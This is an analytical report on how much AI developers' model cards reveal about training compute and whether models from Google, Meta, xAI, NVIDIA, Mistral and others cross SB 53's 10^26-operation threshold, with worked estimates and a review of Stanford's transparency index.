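| Training tokens | Absent | "large-scale, diverse collection of data" | The pre-training data |
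| Chips or chip-hours | Type only | "Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)" | The chips used for training |
| Duration | Absent | "throughout and after the model's training" | When Google ran its evaluations |
| Cost or energy | Absent | "operate sustainably" | A company commitment |
| Post-training share | Absent | "reinforcement learning data" | One part of the post-training data |
| Scale relative to an earlier model | Absent | "significantly outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro" | Test scores |

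Outsiders can calculate almost nothing from a chip type without a quantity. Google has built several generations of TPU, and the card does not identify which one Google used, so even the peak speed of each chip is unknown. If one generation is four times as fast as another, the same number of chip-hours could represent four times as many operations.

The number of chips and the length of the run matter as much. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% utilisation for 90 days, 5,000 chips would perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations, well under the legal threshold, while 50,000 would perform 1.6 × 10^26, which is over it. The card describes TPU Pods as "large clusters of TPUs", which might apply to both.

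Google's wording has also changed little from model to model. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) describes the hardware in almost the same sentences as the Gemini 3 Pro card, including the remark about large clusters. Google could have used ten times as many chips for Gemini 3 Pro as for Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to change the passage.

The card gives more detail about architecture. Google states that Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, so an outsider who learned its total size from a leak would know not to use that number directly in the formula for training compute. The card gives neither the total nor the active number of parameters.

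Google also lists AI-generated synthetic data among its training material, which SB 53's counting rule does not clearly cover.

Google states in the model card, under "Model dependencies", that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. The legal count of its training operations therefore includes none from earlier models.

### Cards that refer to earlier cards

A reader has to open five Google DeepMind documents to find out what hardware Google used for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) refers readers to *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which refers them to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. That card refers them to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), which refers them to *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), where Google again states that it used TPUs but doesn't give a number. For the architecture and training data, the reader needs a sixth document, the Gemini 3 Pro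 card. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers to that card directly.

Everything these 2026 cards convey about training hardware thus comes from two cards that Google published before SB 53 was in force. Referring to older cards is convenient for Google and harmless when nothing has changed, but the training data clearly has changed. Google gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 and warns that in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the family. The references for training data lead back to a card from November 2025, which cannot describe text written the following spring. Google must have trained the model, or one of its predecessors, on newer material. An outsider would need to know how much Google added in order to update an estimate.

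The amount could decide a model's legal status. Google describes each Flash model as "based on" the one before, and Gemini 3 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Gemini 3 Pro took 9 × 10^25 operations and that Google made each later model in the series by training its predecessor for another 3 × 10^24. The totals would be:

| Model | Cumulative operations | Above 10^26? |
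| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

In this example, the series becomes subject to the act at Gemini 3.7 Flash, but nothing in the cards marks the change. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and "based on" may instead mean that Google made Gemini 3 Flash as a separate, smaller model that learned from Gemini 3 Pro's output. The count would then restart at Gemini 3 Flash, and all the Flash models could be far below the threshold. Google does not state in the cards which method it used.

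Google also reuses safety results from earlier models. It did not run its full set of frontier safety tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning that the model had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had passed. It did run extra cybersecurity tests, because earlier models in the series had reached an alert level. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it relied on its results for Gemini 3.7 Flash. As with OpenAI's framework, the decision depends on what a model can do, so an outsider cannot infer from the lack of new tests that Google did little new training.

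The texts of the Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash cards mention neither SB 53 nor 10^26 operations. Like the Astra card, they also lack two of the basic items the act requires: a list of supported human languages and a way to contact the developer. Google may publish those elsewhere. It may also have issued the cards simply because it issues one for nearly every model. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, includes image, music and robotics models as well as small open ones.

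### Gemini 4 Argon

Google presented Gemini 4 Argon, then its new flagship, on 30 September 2026. Two documents accompany it, including a model card that the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes as a "compact 14 pages". thezvi summarises the card's account of training in two sentences, saying that Google used the usual kinds of data and methods and trained on TPUs with JAX and ML Pathways. Google used the same hardware and software for Gemini 3 Pro. The summary gives no chip count, compute total or model size.

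The longer document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is a 217-page safety and security report. According to the contents list, its "Model Training" section starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9, so the account of training is less than two pages long. It is part of a chapter on safety measures and, according to thezvi, covers filtering the data, monitoring pre-training, and using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model safer.

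thezvi would have liked more detail in that chapter and attributes its vagueness to trade secrets. SB 53 does not require Google to justify vague wording as it would a redaction.

The missing figures make it harder to explain Argon's results. Google reports a "significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in the areas covered by its safety framework, and cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching several of the framework's risk thresholds. The jump could have come from a much larger training run or from better methods at the same scale. Readers who know only that both Gemini 3 Pro and Argon ran on TPUs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

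Argon's knowledge cutoff is March 2026, so Google trained it on the most recent text sometime between then and the end of September. Google could have started the run on older text well before March, so the cutoff does not limit the run's total duration.

### Google's smaller and newer Gemini 4 models

Three more Gemini 4 models followed in November: Carbon on the 10th, Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th, according to Playtech's *Google Gemini 4 are patru modele AI*. Google recommends Carbon for the hardest projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday work and Neon for tasks in between.

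The closest thing to a comparison of scale for these models is in Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, which says that Neon came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, "just behind larger, slower models". That would make Neon smaller than the two models above it, but the sentence does not name them or say how much larger they are. If either belongs to a competitor, Google may be guessing its size. The comparison is also of model size rather than training computation, and a small model trained on enough text can take more operations to train than a large one.

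Prices do not help rank the models in the family. Neon costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* gives Carbon's introductory prices as $2 and $10, rising later to $4 and $20. Carbon is cheaper than Neon during the introductory period and more expensive after it, with no change in either model. Test scores do not help either. Playtech reports that Hydrogen, the quick model, scored 51 on the index and Argon scored 50.

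When Google announced Carbon in late October, two weeks after opening Argon to the public, an executive described it as "building on Gemini 4 Argon". Under SB 53, Argon's operations count toward Carbon's total if Google made Carbon by training Argon further, but not if it only reused Argon's methods. The short gap between the launches does not show which it did, because Google could have trained the two models at the same time.

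### Late cards

Google has published a model card late before. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without one, although Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson had told the magazine a week earlier that the documents were "forthcoming". The card appeared later that month. It named only TPUs as hardware, so the delay did not keep any figure about scale from the public.

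That promise was voluntary. Since January 2026, publishing the document late can violate SB 53 if the model is above the threshold. The act requires the developer to publish the transparency report by the time it deploys the model, so the due date in a staged launch depends on which stage counts as deployment.

Google, for example, widened access to Argon on 13 October, and its index gives the same date for Argon's card. That is the date Google either published or last updated the card, so an earlier version may have existed on 30 September, when some people already had access. The safety report is dated October 2026. If those people were customers and no earlier document contained the required information, the report was late. If they were mainly helping Google evaluate the model, their access did not count as deployment, and 13 October was soon enough.

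Carbon raises the same question. In late October, Google planned to give it to a select group of cybersecurity experts that week, and then gradually to other trusted partners. A version of the index whose newest entry is dated 5 November has no card for Carbon, which suggests that the first outside experts used the model before its card was listed. Because that date is five days before the general release, the index does not show that Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon reached the public without a card. Whether the act allowed that early use depends on what the experts were doing with the model and on a compute total that Google has no duty to publish.

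### Meta's comparison with Llama 4

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Anyone could download Meta's earlier open-weight Llama models and count their parameters, but outsiders cannot do this with Muse Spark because it is available only through Meta's own products and services. *Life After Llama*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that Meta did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru, adds that the launch materials omitted the size of the cluster, the type of chip, the total number of operations and the length of the final training run.

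Meta did publish one relative figure. In the technical post introducing Muse Spark, Meta claimed that it could now reach the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". *Life After Llama* paraphrases this as Muse Spark matching Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the processing. A reader could conclude that training Muse Spark took less than a tenth of Maverick's compute, which Meta did not claim.

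What Meta measured was the efficiency of its methods. It trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law to them, which is a curve that relates training compute to performance. It then used the curve to compare how many operations the old and new methods need to reach a given level. A common form for such a curve is:

error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Because b is usually small, a modest improvement in quality corresponds to a large reduction in compute. If b is 0.05 for both sets of methods, and the new methods lower the error by 11% at equal compute, they reach any given error with about a tenth of the compute the old methods need.

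An outsider needs a figure for Maverick to convert the ratio into a number of operations. If Maverick took 2 × 10^24 operations, the ratio for small models holds at Maverick's scale, and both sides of the comparison cover the same stages of training, then Meta could build an equally capable model with fewer than 2 × 10^23 operations, or less than 0.2% of the legal threshold. If Maverick actually took twice as many operations, that upper limit would also double.

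This is an upper limit on the compute Meta would need to train another model as capable as Maverick. The ratio does not limit the compute used for Muse Spark, which is a different and presumably much stronger model. *Life After Llama* places Muse Spark fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table shows three possible compute totals for Muse Spark and, on the same assumptions, how much compute Meta would have needed to get equal results with its old methods.

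| Muse Spark's actual compute | Equivalent with the Llama 4 methods | Above 10^26 operations? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^24 | More than 25 times Maverick's | No |
| 5 × 10^25 | More than 250 times Maverick's | No |
| 5 × 10^26 | More than 2,500 times Maverick's | Yes |

All three are consistent with Meta's claim. The claim also doesn't set a minimum for the number of operations used to train Muse Spark. If Muse Spark is more capable than Maverick, training it must have taken more operations than Meta would now need to match Maverick. But "over an order of magnitude" could mean a saving of 12 times or 50 times, so the number needed to match Maverick could be very small.

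The ratio may also not hold for large models. If the old and new curves have different values of b, the saving changes with scale, so a result from small models may be wrong for a run near 10^26 operations. Meta's comparison appears in a passage on pre-training, so it probably leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts.

The post also gives a loose upper bound on the training run's duration. Meta writes that it rebuilt its pre-training methods over the previous nine months, so a run that used the finished methods must have taken less time than that. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100 chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^26 operations in nine months. A tenth as many chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^25, just short of the threshold, so the bound does not help without a chip count.

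Fortune (2026) reports that Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", on which each generation validates the one before. This hints that Muse Spark is smaller than the models Meta intends to build next. Meta has since released other models, including Muse Wonder, and the comparison with Maverick gives no information about their size either.

SB 53 did not require Meta to publish the ratio and does not require it to repeat the comparison for later models. The act's rule against false statements probably does not cover the ratio.

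### Grok 4 and its successors

xAI's safety documents date from before SB 53 as well. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September 2025, covers three kinds of safety evaluation: how easily people could abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies of its own, and whether it has abilities that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes. xAI ran all of these tests on a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy of the model saved shortly before training ended. The version it released may therefore have had slightly more training than the version it tested.

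Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Unlike Meta's ratio, this is an absolute amount, but the figure did not come from xAI. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so California did not require a transparency report for its launch.

The estimated 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 347 million chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. That is 145 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips, or 72 days on 200,000. If xAI announced only the size of its cluster, outsiders would still have to guess how long the run lasted and how many of the chips it used.

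Reinforcement learning adds another uncertainty, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while a model is generating answers. Suppose that xAI had divided the 347 million chip-hours equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Taking the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, utilisation would be 25% for the first half and 12.5% for the second. The total would be:

1.56 × 10^26 + 0.78 × 10^26 = 2.3 × 10^26 operations

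That is less than half of the original figure, for the same hardware and time. A claim that reinforcement learning was as large as pre-training would therefore need to specify whether it compares chip-hours or operations. In this example, reinforcement learning that used as many chip-hours as pre-training would perform about half as many operations.

Whether Grok 4 is certain to be above the threshold depends on how accurate the estimate is. Epoch AI allows a factor of three for the entries it is most confident in, which would give a range of 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27, entirely above the threshold. It allows a factor of ten for entries it calls "likely", and that range would start at 5 × 10^25, below the threshold.

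Training compute is harder to estimate for the later Grok models. Hindustan Times gives Grok 4.7 a score of 34 on an index of nine benchmarks, against 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 for Muse Wonder, but a low score does not mean that Grok 4.7 took little compute. If xAI made it by training Grok 4 further, its legal total includes all of Grok 4's operations, so it would be at least 5 × 10^26 if Epoch AI's estimate is right. If xAI trained it from scratch, the Grok 4 estimate sets no minimum. Readers cannot tell which xAI did from the version number alone. A line on model dependencies, like the one in Google's cards, would be enough to show whether the Grok 4 estimate applies to Grok 4.7.

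## Open-weight model cards that state size or compute

NVIDIA has published the training compute for one of its open-weight models, Nemotron Nano 9B v2, broken down by stage. The total is 1.53 × 10^24 operations, about 1.5% of the 10^26 threshold. Developers of larger open-weight models often publish enough about model size and training data for readers to estimate the total. None of the six models examined below appears to reach the threshold. The closest is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, at 38% of it.

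### The compute table for Nemotron Nano 9B v2

The table is in the model's August 2025 card, NVIDIA's *Upload 5 files* (2025), which is preserved on a mirror of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. NVIDIA first trained a model with 12 billion parameters. It then pruned the model to 9 billion by removing the less useful parts, and used distillation to recover the lost quality.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Energy (MWh) |
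| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training, 12 billion parameters | 20 trillion | 1.45 × 10^24 | 708.3 |
| Post-training, 12 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 7.25 × 10^22 | 35.6 |
| Pruning and distillation to 9 billion | 142 billion | 7.72 × 10^21 | 3.7 |
| Total | 21.1 trillion | 1.53 × 10^24 | 747.6 |

NVIDIA's compute total for the smaller model includes the training of the larger model it was made from. The last stage alone accounts for 0.5% of that total. SB 53 also counts compute cumulatively when a developer modifies an earlier model.

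NVIDIA probably calculated these numbers with the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token. For 12 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.44 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly the pre-training figure. The post-training figure is based on the same number of operations per token, so it may be too low if post-training included reinforcement learning.

The distillation row comes to about 54 billion operations per token, or six for each of 9 billion parameters. That figure doesn't include running the larger model as a teacher. If the teacher was the 12-billion-parameter model and processed every token, it would have added about 3.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.2% of the total. An omission of that size would matter only for a model very close to the threshold.

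Energy per operation is nearly the same in all three rows, so NVIDIA probably derived the energy and compute figures one from the other instead of metering each stage. The energy figures are therefore not an independent check on the compute, but they can be used to test how well an outsider could estimate compute from energy alone. On Epoch AI's assumptions about power, 747.6 megawatt-hours would run H100 chips for about 543,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 7.8 × 10^23 operations, half of what NVIDIA states. One likely reason for the gap is that NVIDIA pre-trained the model in the faster 8-bit format. NVIDIA may also have left cooling and other overheads out of the energy figures.

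The table's location differs between copies of the card. The version in NVIDIA's own model catalogue, updated on the day of release, has no computing section between the references and the input specifications (NVIDIA, 2025). A reader who checked only that part of the catalogue could conclude that NVIDIA had published no compute figure.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra and Super

NVIDIA released a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on 4 June 2026. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, a DeepLearning.AI article, calls it the company's largest model and among the most open from any developer. NVIDIA (2026) gives the model's size and the amount of pre-training text in the model card, but no total for compute or energy.

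| Checklist figure | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 1.53 × 10^24 | Absent |
| Parameters | 12 billion, pruned to 9 billion | 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active |
| Training tokens | 21.1 trillion | About 20 trillion in pre-training |
| Chips or chip-hours | None in the compute table | Absent |
| Duration | "Model dates" of June to August 2025 | "Model dates" of December 2025 to April 2026 |
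| Cost or energy | 747.6 MWh | Absent |
| Post-training share | About 5%, including distillation | Absent, though the card describes the methods |
| Scale relative to an earlier model | None in the compute table | Absent |

Because Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses only the active parameters:

6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6.6 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fifteenth of the threshold. Even with all 550 billion parameters, the result would be 6.6 × 10^25, still below it.

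The card also lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, less than the 20 trillion used in pre-training, presumably because NVIDIA used some text more than once. Using the smaller number in the formula would give 4.9 × 10^24, about a quarter too low.

After pre-training, NVIDIA fine-tuned Ultra, applied reinforcement learning, and then trained it on its own answers with guidance from several teacher models. The card gives no operation count for these stages. To bring Ultra to the threshold, they would have had to use about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, 14 times as many as pre-training. If they used as many as pre-training, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25.

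Ultra also gives a sense of how much it matters that SB 53 does not address synthetic data. NVIDIA lists 427.9 billion tokens of code data that it generated with phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2% of Ultra's pre-training compute. NVIDIA used many other synthetic data sets, some of undisclosed size, but they would have to be enormous to change Ultra's legal status.

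The "model dates" are a poor measure of how long the training run lasted. Ultra's dates end in April 2026, but NVIDIA gives May 2026 as the cutoff for the model's post-training data. The dates may cover only part of the development, and they do not show how many days the chips spent training.

Estimating a model's training compute requires both its token count and its parameter count. NVIDIA pre-trained Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model in the family, on more than 25 trillion tokens, which is more than it used for Ultra. But Super has only 12 billion active parameters, so its pre-training took about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, just over a quarter of Ultra's.

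### Mistral Large 3 and Large 4

The French developer Mistral AI gives less information about its newest large model. *Mistral Large 4*, its product page for the October 2026 model, describes an open-weight mixture-of-experts model but gives none of the eight checklist figures. The number of parameters can be counted from the weights, but how much text the model was trained on cannot.

Reports put Large 4 at 49 billion active parameters. To reach the threshold in pre-training, it would have needed:

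10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) = 3.4 × 10^14 tokens

Large 4 would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the 10^26-operation threshold, 17 times as many as NVIDIA used for Ultra. If Mistral AI used 40 trillion, pre-training took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Large 4 is therefore very unlikely to be a frontier model unless the reported size is badly wrong or Mistral AI did an extraordinary amount of post-training.

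Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, can be placed below the threshold of 10^26 operations using its chip count and release date. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* states that the company trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at 40% utilisation, 3,000 of them would need 964 days to perform 10^26 operations. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) dates the model to 2 December 2025, so the run would have had to start in April 2023, before NVIDIA had announced the H200. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed, the run would still take about 16 months.

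The chip count is enough here, even without a duration, because the cluster is so small. A count of 100,000 chips would not be enough on its own.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published an unusually complete set of figures for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Its technical report states that Meta pre-trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost 50 times the compute used for the largest Llama 2 model. The model card lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours of training.

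With both kinds of figure, readers can check one against the other. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's number. The chip-hours at 40% utilisation give 4.4 × 10^25, about 17% more. The two agree exactly at a utilisation of 34%, within the range that Epoch AI considers typical. (Epoch AI's mid-2025 list credited only Inflection-2 with a developer-reported total above 10^25, presumably because it calculated Llama's total from size and data.)

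The model would have reached 10^26 operations only if post-training used 1.6 times as many operations as pre-training. If the 30.84 million chip-hours include post-training, the chips would have needed to run at about 90% of their 16-bit peak throughout to reach that total, which is above any normal utilisation.

### Which models reach the threshold

The table compares the six models. Its entries for the two Mistral models include an assumption that Mistral AI has not confirmed. The last column shows how much pre-training text each model would need to reach the threshold without any post-training.

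| Model | Basis for the count | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Stated by NVIDIA, all stages | 1.53 × 10^24 | 1.5% | 1,390 trillion (12-billion-parameter base) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Active parameters and tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8% | 1,390 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Active parameters and tokens | 6.6 × 10^24 | 6.6% | 303 trillion |
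| Mistral Large 3 | 3,000 chips for an assumed 90 days | 9.3 × 10^24 | 9% | 407 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Reported active parameters, assumed 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% | 340 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Stated by Meta, pre-training only | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | 41 trillion |

The oldest model comes closest because it is dense, meaning every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Ultra and Large 3 have more total parameters but use fewer than 60 billion per token.

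The same test works for other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 or Meta's Muse Glimmer. Dividing 16,700 by the number of active parameters in billions gives the trillions of tokens needed to reach 10^26. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 167 trillion tokens. If the developer's stated token count is far below that number, only very heavy post-training could make it a frontier model.

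These figures support the claim that developers mostly publish compute totals for models that the state laws do not cover. The totals that NVIDIA, Meta and Inflection published are all below the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model fits this pattern. The much larger figures for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are outside estimates. But this is a small group of models, and a developer could publish a total above the threshold at any time.

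Neither state exempts models that people can download, so these models fall outside the laws for other reasons. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 45 trillion tokens and released it in 2026, California's law would have required a transparency report.

Published figures also help companies that build on open models. A company that fine-tunes Ultra can work out whether it has become a frontier developer, unlike the company in Curl's example that builds on Qwen. Even if the law counts all the operations NVIDIA used to train Ultra, the company would have to add more than ten times as many to cross the threshold.

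### Why these developers disclose more

An open-weight model's files already reveal its parameter count, so publishing the count discloses almost nothing new. The configuration file normally also shows how many experts process each token, which lets a reader work out the number of active parameters. The files don't reveal token counts, chip-hours or energy use, which the developer has to choose to publish.

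NVIDIA has published a "Public Summary of Training Content" for another Nemotron model, a numbered form that names an authorised representative in Germany. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide this kind of summary, and the Ultra card also refers to one. The form is mainly about data, so the requirement is a better explanation for the long lists of data sets than for the compute table.

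Forms can also lead developers to give vaguer numbers than they otherwise would. In the catalogue copy of the Nano card, NVIDIA gives the training data size as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens", but a few paragraphs later says it pre-trained the model on about 20 trillion. Someone who used 10 trillion to estimate training compute would get about half the figure that 20 trillion gives.

NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to be open, because it earns most of its money from chips and gains when other companies use them to train and run large models. According to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, the company is releasing Ultra's training recipes, data and reinforcement-learning environments along with the weights. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of published pre-training data across the Nemotron family. Since NVIDIA releases this much, withholding an operation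 count would protect little.

### What the cards show about feasibility

The Nano card shows that a developer can state training compute in a four-line table and make clear which stages the total includes. Calculating the figures required only the model's size at each stage and the number of tokens it processed, which any developer needs to know to plan a run. Meta did much the same for a model that took 25 times as much compute to train.

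Neither example involves counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, which is the hardest part. NVIDIA used separate groups of chips to generate Ultra's answers and to train on them, and would have had to count both to publish a full total. That is more work than multiplying parameters by tokens, but a developer that logs its chip-hours could at least give an estimate with a margin of error. A rough estimate would be enough to settle the legal status of a model at 6.6% of the threshold, but a model at 95% would need agreed rules on what to count.

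These cards are a weaker guide to what a closed developer would lose by publishing its total training compute, because the developers that publish totals may be those with the least to lose. Once NVIDIA had disclosed the Nano model's size and token count, competitors could calculate its compute to within a few per cent, so publishing the total added almost nothing. A total for GPT-6 Astra would be new information, because OpenAI has published neither its size nor its token count. Competitors could not work out those two numbers from the total alone, since 10^27 operations could mean 1 trillion active parameters and 167 trillion tokens, or 2 trillion and 83 trillion. But they would learn how much compute OpenAI had needed to reach Astra's level of ability, which a closed developer might call a trade secret.

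## What an outsider can work out from the documents

The table compares eight models from seven developers on the training-scale checklist. An amount is a number of parameters, tokens, chips or the like, and a ratio is a comparison with another model or method. The last column shows where the figures appeared and whether a state law is known to have required the document.

| Developer and model | Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Chips or chip-hours | Duration | Cost or energy | Post-training share | Relative scale | Mandated document? |
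| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Absent | Absent | Absent | Amount | Absent | Absent | Absent | Rank only ("largest") | No, press statements |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (card summary) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No figure |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent (type only) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No figure |
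| Meta, Muse Spark | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ratio (of methods) | No, technical post |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No figure |
| Mistral AI, Large 3 | Absent | Amount | Absent | Amount | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No, model page |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Absent | Amount | Amount | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No, model card |
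| NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Amount | Amount | Amount | Absent | Absent | Amount | Amount | Absent | No, model card |

The 40 cells for the five closed models contain one amount, one ratio and one ranking. The 24 cells for the three open-weight models contain nine amounts. All three open-weight models were trained with well under 10^26 operations, so neither state's law would require a report on them.

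The closed developers each disclosed different information. OpenAI gave a chip count but no duration, Google named a chip type but gave no quantity, and Meta gave a ratio but didn't say how much compute Muse Spark used. Only OpenAI's figure is close to usable, because a reader who also knew the duration could roughly estimate total compute.

The open-weight group is also growing. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which makes the model's parameter count public.

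Some of the closed models already have successors. thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, and PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index.

### Stanford's transparency index

A wider survey found much the same pattern before SB 53 took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, has graded AI companies on openness since 2023. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated that edition as current in October 2026.

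Each indicator is worth one point or nothing. Nine of them concern compute:

- operations used in the final training run
- operations including research and experiments
- duration of the final run
- type and amount of hardware
- who provided the computers
- energy used
- carbon emitted
- water used
- how the company divided its compute among its teams

Three more checklist figures come under other headings: the size of the training data, the size of the model and its cost. None of the index's one-line definitions covers either the post-training share or scale relative to an earlier model.

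Two members of the team scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They discussed and resolved their disagreements, then sent the results to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at that stage.

| Company and model | Compute indicators met, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| IBM Granite 3.3, Writer Palmyra X5 | 9 |
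| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs Jamba 1.6, Meta Llama 4 | 2 |
| Alibaba Qwen 3, Amazon Nova Premier, Google Gemini 2.5, xAI Grok 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic Claude 4, Midjourney V7, Mistral Medium 3, OpenAI o3 | 0 |

The average is 26%, but it falls to 12% without IBM and Writer. Nine companies named their compute provider, and no others scored any points. Google, xAI, Amazon and Alibaba therefore each earned their single point for naming their provider, which reveals little about training scale.

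Only IBM and Writer disclosed the number of operations used in the final run, and they were also the only companies to give a cost. Writer put its compute spending at about $6 million, which buys between 2.9 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations at the chip prices Denain and Wu assume, with H100s at 40% utilisation. That is at most 6% of the legal threshold. IBM spent about $2 million on the final pre-training run of its Granite 3 8B model, enough for at most 2% of the threshold. It spent another $2 million on post-training and related experiments. IBM is one of the few companies to give any indication of how the two stages compare.

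Wan and colleagues found the least openness about compute at the developers whose models, by Epoch AI's estimates, used the most of it.

A yes-or-no score can miss figures that an outsider could use. Meta earned no point for Llama 4's hardware because it named the chip but not the quantity, yet it did state that pre-training took a cumulative 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or twice as many if Meta used 8-bit arithmetic throughout. This estimate provides the baseline missing from Meta's ratio for Muse Spark. If Meta's new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, they would need fewer than about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the threshold. The total for Muse Spark remains unknown.

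Even a company with a full score may not have disclosed nine numbers, because it can earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

### How disclosure changed between editions

The average score across all 100 indicators was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Part of the recent fall comes from changes to the index. The team introduced 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74%. This affects the average because companies writing their own reports often release information that the researchers could not have found.

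The compute indicators changed less than most, and some companies disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 operations and an energy range for its model, but it gave neither for its next model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta replaced its chip count of 16,000 with GPU-hours, which are arguably better for estimating compute.

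NVIDIA declined to take part in the 2025 edition of the index, though it published a full compute table for Nemotron Nano that year. The index therefore misses at least one developer that was open about compute for some models.

Google justified withholding its operation counts from the index by arguing that the counts, combined with parameter numbers and descriptions of the architecture and data, could help competitors work out its approach. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

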